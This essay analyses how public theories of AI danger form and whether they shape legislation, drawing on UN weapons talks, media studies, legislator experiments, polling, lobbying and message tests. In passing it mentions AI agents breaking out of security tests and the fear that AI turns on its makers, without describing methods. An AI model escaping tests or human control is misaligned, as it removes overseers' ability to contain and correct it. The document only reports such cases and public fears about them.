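At UN talks in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules, which António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and many countries had wanted. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

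Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the dispute was mainly over the word "negotiate", which Russia refused to accept in the final report. The governments agreed instead to draw up "an instrument" by consensus, without deciding its contents or whether it would be binding. Experts can therefore start drafting, but any one country can hold up the result.

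Fiction explains very little of this. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the talks stalled because the weapons convention takes decisions by consensus and some military powers want to develop the weapons without restrictions. The rulebook's supporters also asked for human control and accountability, which people can want without expecting machines to revolt. At most, the films may have helped keep the talks in the news for thirteen years.

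### What science fiction viewers think of technology

Regular viewers of science fiction tend to be less hostile to new technology than other people, which is evidence against the idea that fiction mostly makes people afraid of it. Earlier studies have linked watching science fiction with support for AI, gene editing and therapeutic cloning. Young and Carpenter's result on weapons is the exception.

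A 2025 study in the *Journal of Science Communication* extended this to two technologies that don't exist yet, mind uploading (copying human minds into computers) and terraforming (making other planets habitable). In February 2024 the researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults about both technologies, how often they watched science fiction, how immersed they felt in it, and how closely they followed science and technology news. They estimated how each of these media measures was related to support for the technologies, allowing for age, income, education, politics, religion and overall viewing.

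People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of both mind uploading and terraforming. Each step up a four-step viewing scale was associated with about 0.3 points more support for mind uploading, on a scale from 0 to 4, and about half that for terraforming. The link with news was stronger, at about 0.4 points for each technology, which suggests that people who follow technology closely in the press are more often enthusiastic than worried.

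Films about uploaded minds are often grim. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, somebody repeatedly electrocutes an uploaded mind. The researchers suggest that even a frightening story can make a technology look possible and exciting. That would be a real effect of fiction, but roughly the opposite of making people afraid.

It could also be no effect at all. Suppose films never change anyone's mind, and 200 people divide evenly into those who love gadgets and those who don't:

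| | People | Watch science fiction | Support mind uploading, whether or not they watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love gadgets | 100 | 60 | 80% |
| Don't love gadgets | 100 | 20 | 40% |

Of the 80 viewers, 56 (48 gadget lovers and 8 others) support mind uploading, or 70%. Of the 120 non-viewers, 64 support it, or 53%. A survey would find a 17-point gap even though the films had no effect on support. Researchers can adjust for a love of gadgets if they have measured it, but other differences they haven't measured can still create a misleading gap.

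People's existing attitudes could also influence what they watch. The 2025 study acknowledges this but considers it unlikely that many people have views on mind uploading strong enough to determine their viewing. That seems right for mind uploading but is less convincing for AI, which people now use every day and argue about. Someone who already distrusts AI could easily choose a film in which it is the villain.

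These surveys also measured support for a technology, not folk theories. Someone may oppose autonomous weapons because they expect dictators to buy them. This is the bad-actors view, and it has little to do with killer robots in films.

### What the news covers

News is another possible source of these theories, and it reaches people who never watch science fiction. In an early content analysis, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017) had crowd workers rate passages about AI published in the *New York Times* over the thirty years to 2016. Coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, which agrees with the later research that Dreksler and colleagues reviewed. But worries about losing control of AI, its ethics and its effect on jobs all grew in the last few years of the period, well before chatbots became popular.

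In a 2020 study, Leila Ouchchy and colleagues categorised the ethical issues that journalists raised and the recommendations they reported in articles on the ethics of AI. They judged the coverage fairly realistic and practical but shallow. A reader would learn that AI raises problems of ethics and regulation, but not much about how those problems arise. This matters for folk theories because a reader who hears of a harm without its cause has to find an explanation elsewhere.

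Both studies describe the press before ChatGPT. The Associated Press story on the Geneva talks, which ABC News published, is one small example of how a current report can handle the same subject. It has "killer robots" in the headline and the first sentence but mentions no films. It describes the risk as machines that kill without human control or accountability. The story attributes the lack of progress to military powers, the consensus rule and technology that moves faster than diplomacy, and its sources want a binding agreement as the remedy. The headline alone could leave a reader with the Frankenstein view, but someone who read the whole story would probably be more annoyed with governments than afraid of robots.

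One article is too small a sample to generalize from, but it shows why researchers should code headlines and pictures separately from the text. Young and Carpenter noticed that the press had illustrated reports on a possible UN treaty with images of the robots from *Terminator*. Many content analyses use text-only databases, so they would miss such pictures and understate how much the news depends on fiction.

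News coverage may also reflect its readers' theories as much as it creates them, because editors who know that people click on stories about killer robots will put killer robots in the headline.

### Presidents at the cinema

The best-known story about fiction and AI policy comes from Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff. In October 2023, after Biden signed an executive order on AI, Reed told the Associated Press that the president had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David. Its villain is an AI that has escaped control. Reed said that if Biden wasn't already worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

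Reed told the story as a light remark about a policy that had been under way for some time. The White House had published principles on AI and people's rights in October 2022, and had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven leading AI companies in July 2023, the month the film came out. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had heard what voice cloning could do. Those are examples of misuse, and a president who had seen only them could have signed much the same order.

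An older anecdote has a clearer sequence of events. In 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and asked his top general whether that could really happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Reagan signed a directive on computer security the following year. The film seems to have prompted the question, while officials supplied the answer and the remedy. But people remember these two films because something happened afterwards, and nobody keeps track of the many films presidents watch that lead to nothing.

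### How to find out

To find out whether stories create these theories, researchers need to know what people believed before they encountered the stories. In a panel study, they could ask the same people several times over a year or more what could go wrong with AI and how it would happen, and record what they watched and read in between. If people took up the Frankenstein view only after seeing a film about a rogue machine, that would strongly support the idea that fiction creates the theory. If their explanation stayed the same and they merely started to mention the film, that would strongly support the idea that fiction gives people examples of what they already believe.

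A study of opinion about AI partly addresses this question. It surveyed the same people more than once and coded what they wrote about AI for frames such as science fiction and the idea that AI is a Pandora's box. People who followed the news more were more likely to use each frame, and news use predicted how attitudes changed later. This is better evidence than a single survey can offer, because the news use came before the change. However, it concerns attitudes rather than folk theories, and keen news readers may have changed their minds for some other reason.

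Adding a lottery would deal with that problem. Suppose researchers gave free tickets for a new film about a rogue AI to a random half of the panel. Among those with tickets, 60% see the film, compared with 20% of the rest. A month later, 14% of the ticket group explain the danger of AI by saying that it will turn on its makers, compared with 10% of the others. Since the tickets were random, the film is the likely reason for the difference, but only the extra 40% who went because of the tickets could have produced it:

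effect of seeing the film = (14% − 10%) / (60% − 20%) = 10 percentage points

The same method would work with newspaper subscriptions. It would need thousands of participants, because a four-point difference is hard to detect in a small sample. Even then, it would measure only the effect of one more film on people who had already seen many. Studying children would be more informative, since they haven't seen most of those films yet.

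A panel study would also be worth running outside the United States. Bode et al. (2024) write in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that relatively little is known about whether stories about AI influence what different publics think, and that studies of opinion on autonomous weapons generally cover one country at a time, usually a Western one. A panel could follow audiences of the same film in Japan and the United States. If the film changed only the Americans' explanations, researchers would have to look for the cause in what each audience already believed.

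## Whether the public's theories reach legislators

The public's theories about AI can affect a law only if legislators come to share them or feel pressure from people who do. Suppose most voters in a state expect AI to escape human control, and one of the state's senators introduces a bill to prevent that. The senator may have listened to the voters. But the voters may have picked up the idea from the senator, or both may have read about an AI that broke out of a test. Or an advocacy group may have run advertisements in the state and given the senator's staff a draft bill.

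These four routes should leave different traces:

| Route | What to expect if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Legislators follow the public | Opinion changes first, and legislators respond soonest where it changed most |
| The public follows party leaders | Leaders take a position first, and their own party's voters drift towards it |
| Both follow the same news | Voters and legislators change at about the same time, soon after an event |
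| Organised groups supply the theory to both | The same arguments and wording turn up in campaigns and bills in many places, whatever local voters think |

Several routes can operate at once. The nearly identical state bills against AI personhood fit the last route, but sponsors may have copied them because their voters already agreed.

### Who tweeted first

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) is the most direct attempt to find out whether the public or legislators first change how they frame AI. Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets from 2017 to 2019 with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned artificial intelligence. He used keyword lists to sort these texts into three frames: innovation (words such as "growth" and "invest"), ethics ("bias" and "privacy"), and competition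 between countries ("China" and "arms race"). A text could fit several frames or none.

Two counts that both grow over three years will look related even if neither affects the other. Schiff therefore mostly compared changes from week to week. One test asked whether Congress also tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public tweeted unusually often (one standard deviation more):

| Subject | Congress's usual tweets per week | Extra tweets when the public tweeted more | Increase |
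|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% |

Only the results for AI in general and for innovation were statistically significant.

The other test looked at the order of events. In simplified form, it fits this equation:

Congress this week = a × Congress in earlier weeks + b × public in earlier weeks + c × newspaper in earlier weeks + unexplained remainder

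If b is clearly above zero, the public's past tweets help to predict what Congress will do next, beyond what Congress's own past behavior predicts. Researchers then say that the public "leads". Schiff also ran the test in the other directions. The public's earlier tweets explained 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and the newspaper explained 4–5%. Congress or the newspaper explained only 1–2% of the variation in the public's attention.

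Schiff concluded that the public leads Congress's attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but has no special influence on its attention to ethics. This is awkward for people who want more public participation, because they expect the public to speak up about ethics. Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that dealt with ethics rose from almost none to about half. The public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%, so Congress's interest probably came from somewhere else. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of federal AI policy, credits advocates of AI ethics with remarkable success in drawing attention to the subject, but only partial success in changing a policy that still served mainly economic and strategic goals. This is more consistent with ethical concerns reaching Congress through organised groups than through the public.

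### Why the tweets settle less than they seem to

The evidence that public attention to AI rose before congressional attention is weaker than it sounds. A surge in public tweets went with 22% more tweets from Congress, while a surge from Congress went with only 2.4% more from the public. Schiff takes this kind of imbalance as a sign that an outside event is less likely to explain both surges. But the two percentages largely describe the same link measured against different baselines. Congress tweeted about AI fewer than seven times in an average week, so one or two extra tweets were a large percentage increase, while 753 extra tweets were a small one for the public, which tweeted more than 31,000 times. The link was about equally significant in both directions.

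Schiff also tried versions of the first test that used only the public's tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier. The effects were smaller and no longer significant. Most of the shared movement therefore happened within a single week, as one would expect if something in the news had prompted both groups. *New York Times* coverage probably wasn't the prompt, because the public's tweets hardly varied with it, but a product launch or a viral video could have reached both groups without the paper.

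Tweets are also a poor measure of folk theories. The ethics list includes both "misuse" and "human control", so a tweet that blames criminals and a tweet that expects AI to escape would count as the same thing. A tweet about killer robots could be counted under the competition frame because it contains "weapon". People who use the #AI hashtag also tend to be younger, more educated and more often male than the general public. Schiff replies that these users resemble the people who vote and contact their representatives, which is a fair point if the question is who influences Congress.

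The data end three years before ChatGPT came out. Only 291 members of Congress tweeted about AI in the period they cover, and voters had little direct experience of it. The public may have more influence now that AI is a campaign issue, or less now that companies spend so much on lobbying.

### Sending legislators a story

An experiment can avoid the problem of who moved first, because the researchers decide who receives a message. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff, who ran the tweet study, and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran such an experiment with a leading AI think tank. They emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the US, offering information about AI and inviting them to an online seminar. Each legislator was randomly assigned one of six versions of the email. Some versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing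 competition between the US and China. Others had expert information with a fact sheet, and the control version had only background on the think tank.

The researchers counted a legislator as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the seminar, or attended it. A story raised engagement by about 30% compared with the background email. For example, if 10 in 100 legislators had responded to the background email, 13 in 100 would have responded to a story. Expert information did about as well. Legislators in both parties engaged with emails about ethical and social harms as much as with emails about economics and China. Legislators were more likely to engage if their state had not yet passed AI laws or if their legislature had more staff and money.

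This is good evidence that an organised group can get legislators' attention with a story, but a click doesn't show how a legislator will vote. A legislator who supports facial recognition might open the story about Williams to see what critics are saying. An aide may have clicked instead, since the journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, describes the recipients as legislative offices, where aides often read the email. The result for stories may hold for other subjects, as Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials on substance use, although the recipients were politicians who had already taken up the issue.

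A group that has a legislator's attention can help write the law, as happened in Idaho. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes how Idaho in 2019 became the first state to regulate programs that assess whether a defendant can safely go home before trial. Companies that insure bail lose business when courts use these programs to release people without it. The head of their trade group, the American Bail Coalition, was central to drafting and amending the bill. Supporters first argued that the programs might be racially biased. When opponents called that speculative, supporters began to stress that nobody could see how the programs worked. The final bill dropped the requirement to show that a program was free of bias, kept the requirement to open it to inspection, and passed unanimously.

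The legislators may sincerely have disliked secret formulas, and perhaps their voters did too. But a business with its own reasons for opposing the technology helped choose how to describe the danger, and its allies changed that description when it met resistance. Anyone who read only the final bill would probably have thought it responded to public worry about mysterious algorithms.

### Whom state legislators follow

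A much larger study of tweets suggests that constituents do influence which topics state legislators take up. New York University research centre CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) analysed 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 by state and national politicians, news outlets and members of the public. State legislators consistently took up topics that people in their own state were discussing, especially people with strong party loyalties who follow state politics closely. They also followed the topics of members of Congress and, to a lesser extent, local media. The researchers found no substantial influence from presidents or national outlets such as CNN and Fox News.

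This counts against the idea that national news sets everyone's agenda, at least at the state level. Congress may be different. *All the Tweets Fit to Print*, a study of about 1.5 million congressional tweets, found that members' tweeting and their national news coverage rose together in the same week, but it found no such link for local coverage. Journalists may be following the tweets, politicians may be tweeting about being in the news, or both may be reacting to events.

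The New York University study covered politics in general, so state legislators may behave differently on AI. It also measured which topics legislators discussed, not their views on those topics. For example, constituents who tweet that AI is out of control may prompt their legislator to tweet about AI as a source of jobs. The finding about loyal partisans is also relevant because their theories may not be typical. Schiff mentions a similar pattern in an earlier study of Congress that covered 100 topics. The general public did not lead, but more attentive groups had some influence.

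### The parties drift apart

In 2024, House leaders set up an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. Two years later, NOTUS, a news outlet that covers Congress, tried to build a database of every member's view of AI. It found enough statements and bills to classify 256 members of the House and Senate. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. In each group, fewer than 15% took the opposite view.

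These labels are rough, and some offices asked to change them. When NOTUS emailed members to check their labels, anxious Democratic staff called to explain that "critical" was too simple, and about a dozen Democrats ended up as "mixed". The only Republican office that asked for a change wanted its member moved from "mixed" to "positive". The database therefore partly records how politicians want to appear. It also doesn't distinguish between folk theories. Greg Landsman, a Democrat from Ohio, made three different complaints to NOTUS, about the concentration of wealth, the cost of data centres and chatbots that say dangerous things to children.

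Voters have moved in the same direction. According to The Washington Times (2026), Republicans and Democrats had about the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats' opinion had become much worse and Republicans' had improved. Axios (2026) reports from the same poll that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

The timing fits the idea that voters follow party leaders, since President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made growing the AI industry a priority. Axios suggests that his enthusiasm may have reassured some Republicans. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found a similar pattern in the US and Germany, where supporters of the Democrats and the Greens were keener than other voters on moderating AI, for example to make it safer or less biased. This matches what those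 parties' leaders say, but people who already favored regulation may have chosen those parties for that reason.

Republican voters have followed their leaders much less on what the government should do. Republican leaders in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, but the Institute for Family Studies (2026) reports that voters in both parties overwhelmingly opposed this in three 2025 polls. The institute's *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* adds that Trump voters in Republican states favoured candidates who would regulate AI companies. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. But *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (CISSM, University of Maryland, 2025) also found that majorities in both parties supported five AI proposals then before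 Congress, even though respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation.

Trump seems to influence how Republicans feel about AI more than which laws they want. State politicians don't always follow him either. A few months after he signed an order against state AI laws, 40% of the Republicans in a March 2026 poll of Ohio legislators wanted states to regulate AI, while 28% preferred the federal government, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it*. Only 40 legislators from both parties responded, so those percentages represent a handful of people.

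### What voters want and what Congress has passed

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 1,397 American adults. Of these, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier, and 13% said it was doing enough. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. A federal ban on AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements had 38% support, while 45% wanted compulsory disclosure and 11% wanted no regulation.

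Congress has passed little of the AI regulation that the public supports in polls. Its most prominent AI law is the Take It Down Act on nonconsensual intimate images, which the House passed by 409 votes to 2. In 2025 the Senate also voted 99 to 1 to remove a House Republican proposal that would have blocked most state AI rules for ten years. That vote was consistent with the polls, but it only left existing laws in place. Public opinion seems to have helped more in stopping an unpopular measure than in passing a popular one.

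Part of the explanation is that people who want more regulation can want very different laws, so 74% support for regulation doesn't mean that the same share supports any particular bill. But the Maryland survey found majority support for specific proposals, which limits how much this can explain.

### Low salience

Salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with others, probably explains more. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* describes a survey in which 81% of American voters said it was essential or important that presidential candidates in 2028 have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But voters can consider many issues important and still choose a candidate based on food prices. The Quinnipiac poll suggests why AI might matter less to their choice. Seventy percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of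 jobs, but 69% of those in work had little or no concern that it would make their own job obsolete.

When few voters follow a technical issue, officials and industry tend to settle it among themselves, which political scientists call "board room politics". Legislators then risk little by ignoring public demand for AI rules, but they may hear complaints immediately if they offend an industry.

Data centres are the exception. Americans opposed building one in their own community by 65% to 24% in the Quinnipiac poll, and voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). People evidently act on AI when it affects their town and they can vote on it directly. These votes are weak evidence about folk theories, though. Opponents in the poll cited electricity costs (72%), water use (64%) and noise (41%),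 but Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so anyone who opposed a data centre because they feared what the AI inside might do could not say so.

### Lobbying and election money

Industry has pressed for a federal block on state AI laws, though voters opposed the block. After Republican leaders failed twice to get it into must-pass bills, Trump ordered officials to propose a national framework that would be "minimally burdensome" to AI companies. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in AI companies, released its own proposal to Congress shortly afterwards. By June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat had introduced a House bill that would set some national safety guidelines while stopping states from regulating AI developers.

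Companies also spend on elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, whose big donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and the president of OpenAI, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

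The spending produced few victories. In the Democratic primary for a New York House seat, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. The networks then mostly avoided close races. In late October, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

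Money can influence legislators without winning many elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, which put small sums into safe races to improve their record of wins. A member who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to pursue AI regulation, even after learning that such spending often fails. But Leading the Future only launched in August 2025, so its money can't explain why Congress passed so little before then, and not all the money opposed regulation. Low salience and disagreement between the parties probably matter more, although the deterrent effect of campaign money is hard to measure because nobody records the bills that members decide not to introduce.

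### Asking legislators and voters the same questions

Current polls of legislators and voters are hard to compare because they ask different questions. Only 10% of the Ohio legislators who responded to one poll said they saw AI primarily in terms of job displacement, while 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities. A legislator could expect job losses and still think of AI mainly as a way to save time. Jacobson and colleagues reduced this problem by reusing many questions from a survey of the public when they polled 129 state legislators, but they ran their poll only once.

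A better study would ask legislators and a sample of their constituents the same open questions about the dangers of AI about every six months, along with where they had heard about those dangers. Coders would sort the answers without knowing which came from legislators. If constituents in some districts adopted the Frankenstein view in spring, and by autumn only the legislators from those districts had adopted it too, that would be strong evidence that legislators follow the public. If legislators and voters across the country changed their views within weeks of an incident, shared news would be the better explanation. Interviews six months apart would miss such a quick change, so researchers would need an extra round soon after any major event.

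To test the influence of organised groups, researchers could randomly choose which legislators a group briefs and check whether those legislators later explain the danger in the group's terms. Working lobbyists can take part in such research, as they did for *Limits of Lobbying*, when they gave state legislators technical information about pending bills. Researchers would also have to start interviewing legislators before anyone drafts a bill, since a sponsor's explanation afterwards may just repeat the argument that helped it pass.

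A survey of local officials in 2022 and 2023 suggests that they can change their minds quickly, since support for regulating AI among Republicans rose to a majority after ChatGPT came out. But recruiting legislators would be the hardest part. Only about 2% of the state legislators invited to the 129-person survey completed it, and those who agree to repeated interviews may already be those who care most about AI.

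## Whether a theory of the danger decides the remedy

Much of the interest in folk theories rests on the claim that changing what people think causes a harm also changes which remedies they find credible. If that claim is false, legislators who adopted the public's theories of AI would still write the same laws.

People's theories of what makes AI dangerous may shape the remedies they support. Someone who blames fraudsters, for example, has little reason to want a ban on training large models. But the influence could also run the other way. A voter who dislikes regulation may blame a few criminals because that makes regulation unnecessary. A poll would find the same link between theory and remedy in either case, so researchers have to change people's theories and see whether their preferred remedies change too. Experiments that described crime as a virus or a beast took this approach, but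 they weren't about AI, and researchers who repeated them had mixed results.

### Messages that changed beliefs about AI

The FrameWorks Institute tested explanations of AI on 8,255 Americans. It dates the work to between December 2022 and August 2024, although it gives dates from July 2022 to March 2023 for the surveys that make up most of it. Three online surveys with 7,867 people tested 32 short messages. Each participant spent at least 30 seconds on one message, or saw none if they were in the control group, and then rated statements about AI. The institute turned the ratings into scores from 0 to 100 and compared each group's average with the control group's:

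| What the message explained | Belief measured | Change compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data produce biased results (two versions) | AI is unbiased | about −3% in both |
| People are involved at every stage of AI (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8%, not significant |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
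| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6%, marginal |

The messages about biased data also raised agreement that biased AI causes harm, by 2.8% to 7.2% depending on the version and the question.

These changes are small. If the control group averaged 60 out of 100, a 6.5% rise would bring the average to about 64. Some of the changes may also be flukes, because with 32 messages, one or two would look significant on any given measure even if none had any effect. Still, they are decent evidence that half a minute of reading can shift what people believe about AI.

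FrameWorks published no results on the second step, from belief to remedy. It did ask participants about policies, such as a US Department of Artificial Intelligence, a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm, and compulsory yearly checks for bias. But it presents its published results, which cover only beliefs, as the data behind its recommendations, so it may have left out weak policy results.

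Weak results would be no surprise, because an effect usually shrinks on its way from a belief to a policy. Suppose a message raises a belief by 5 points, and each extra point of belief raises support for a remedy by 0.4 points:

effect on the remedy = 5 × 0.4 = 2 points

If the groups were equal in size, each message had about 225 readers. If their answers typically differed from the average by about 20 points, any difference between groups smaller than about 4 points would usually look like chance. Detecting a 2-point effect reliably would take roughly 1,600 people per message.

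Some of the messages also included policy demands. The one about biased data ended with a demand for stricter regulation of the data that companies use to train AI. If its readers had become more supportive of such regulation, it would be unclear whether the explanation or the demand had persuaded them.

### Remedies people suggested themselves

One metaphor in the FrameWorks Institute's short interviews compared AI to an amplifier that turns up the volume of the biases in its data. The text proposed no solution, but the institute reports that participants who discussed the metaphor suggested more government regulation, better training for programmers, media literacy lessons for users, and notices on AI that uses biased information.

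This counts against the claim, because one explanation produced four remedies, each giving the work to a different group of people. The metaphor seems to have convinced participants that there was a problem, but not to have given them a shared idea of who should solve it. In a later round, people who read about corporate power suggested transparent data and better regulation of the industry. Those remedies seem to match the theory more closely, but the texts had already called for holding corporations accountable or giving people rights over their data.

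People may not follow the causal story very closely. In focus groups, FrameWorks used an example in which a health insurer's program rates Black patients as high-risk because Black families have historically spent less on health care, and so denies them extra care. In the best-known real case, the program made the opposite inference. Researchers reported in *Science* in 2019 that a widely used program treated low spending as a sign of good health, and so offered Black patients less help than equally sick white patients. Participants unanimously agreed that AI should not cause harm, but they could easily have agreed to that without following either version.

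### Jobs, children and extinction

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

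Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. People were more likely to pick messages about mental health, inequality and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

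This method measures the messages' relative strength, but not how many people each would move to act. It counts someone against the extinction message if they would sign a petition about extinction but would sign one about jobs first. Jobs, the winning theme, may not lead to much political action either. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

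The themes are also harms, not theories of what causes them. A parent who worries about a child's friendship with a chatbot may blame the company, the machine or a predator who misuses it. Participants in the message test weren't asked what the government should do either, so the test can't show whether a theory of the danger leads people to favor a particular remedy.

Trippenbach and colleagues build their strategy on the claim that a theory of the danger decides the remedy, but the strategy works only if that claim is at least partly false. They take the risk of extinction seriously and want laws that reduce it, but they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children. They hope that public anger about chatbots and teenage suicides will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. If the claim were strictly true,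 people who worry about children would ask only for age limits on chatbots, which the researchers admit could happen.

### Whom people expect to fix it

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 960 Americans on who should address the potential harms of generative AI. Of the respondents, 48.9% named governments or regulators, 46.7% AI companies, 11.6% users and 7.1% the general public. Almost 30% thought the work should be shared.

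Participants often assigned responsibility according to the problem. They tended to want governments and companies to deal with careless data collection, missing safeguards and AI's water and energy use. They wanted users to check facts and avoid relying on AI too much. One person took the bad-actors view and called for strong regulation of AI's uses so that people couldn't use it to "steal, scam, cheat". Another, worried about lost jobs, wanted a universal basic income.

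This roughly fits the claim, but these participants chose which problems to mention, so someone who already wanted a basic income may have mentioned jobs for that reason.

Another part of the survey suggests that people don't think much about causes. Participants read about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one scenario, Waso says that no African country has a name that starts with K. In another, it suggests a recipe containing nuts to someone whose dinner guest is allergic to them. Li and colleagues class both as failures of common-sense reasoning. But participants worried about false beliefs in the first case and bodily injury in the second, and named much the same risks whether or not they had read about the mistake.

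If people mostly think about what could happen in a given setting, their choice of remedy may depend more on the harm than on what they think caused it. Someone afraid of poisoning a guest will want a warning on the recipe whether they think Waso lacks common sense, learned from bad data or copied a prankster. A theory of the cause seems more likely to decide the remedy when the danger has no familiar setting, as with loss of control, because people then have little else to go on.

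### Who decides what counts as a misconception

Another problem with experiments of this kind is that the researchers decide which beliefs are mistakes. The FrameWorks Institute listed "AI can develop a consciousness" and "AI does not need human input" as misconceptions. It advises campaigners to say that AI isn't aware or conscious like humans, partly because this makes existential fears less prominent. People in its focus groups and interviews who had thought AI might one day take over seemed reassured.

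Researchers who study catastrophic risk would say that the message had misled people, since the argument about unintended aims doesn't require a conscious machine. They also want to correct the belief that AI is only a tool, which Field's survey of experts linked to unfamiliarity with safety research. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the public's lack of interest in extinction to psychological factors such as a reluctance to think about death and a poor grasp of exponential growth. They don't seriously consider that people might have good reasons for doubt.

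Each side is right about some systems. The definition FrameWorks recommends, a computer process that identifies patterns in large amounts of data, suits a program that predicts where the police will make arrests, but it poorly describes an agent that breaks out of a security test. But people choose the training data and decide where to use the resulting system, and someone who thinks AI does everything by itself will overlook those people.

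The standard researchers use to judge people's opinions affects what the experiments can show. If a message makes people less afraid of a takeover and more supportive of rules about data, one group of researchers will call it education and the other will call it misinformation. Researchers who try to correct a folk theory have already taken a side, because the theory they treat as correct favors particular remedies. They could avoid this by testing messages from both groups in the same survey and reporting how opinions changed, without marking any of them as right or wrong.

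### Legislators who share a worry but not a remedy

Legislators have to choose a remedy, so their answers are a harder test than the public's of whether a theory of the danger decides that choice. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. Few of those invited took part, and Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators.

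| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% |
| Government should oversee AI without formal regulation | 33% | 53% |
| Risks of recommendation systems outweigh the benefits | 53% | 48% |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

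Members of the two parties were about equally worried, but Democrats were far more likely to want formal regulation, so how worried people are about AI doesn't determine which remedy they want. The sample had only about 43 Democrats, but a gap of 29 points is probably not all due to chance.

Legislators who shared a worry about "social and ethical risks" did not necessarily share a theory of the danger. A Democrat may have been thinking of biased hiring software and a Republican of government surveillance. The researchers also looked for patterns across 12 questions that 91 legislators had answered in full. In the strongest pattern, legislators who stressed ethics also tended to favour regulation and careful management, while others stressed innovation. Party had little to do with this pattern and mattered mainly in a second, weaker one. Legislators' views of the problem were therefore linked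 to the remedies they favoured, although the survey can't show which came first.

### From bias to secrecy in Idaho

Idaho's 2019 law on programs that assess defendants before trial is the clearest case of a problem and its remedy changing together. The bill, which bail insurers helped write, was at first about racial bias, and its remedy matched that concern because it would have required proof that a program was free of bias. Jacobson and colleagues used the hearings to reconstruct how both changed.

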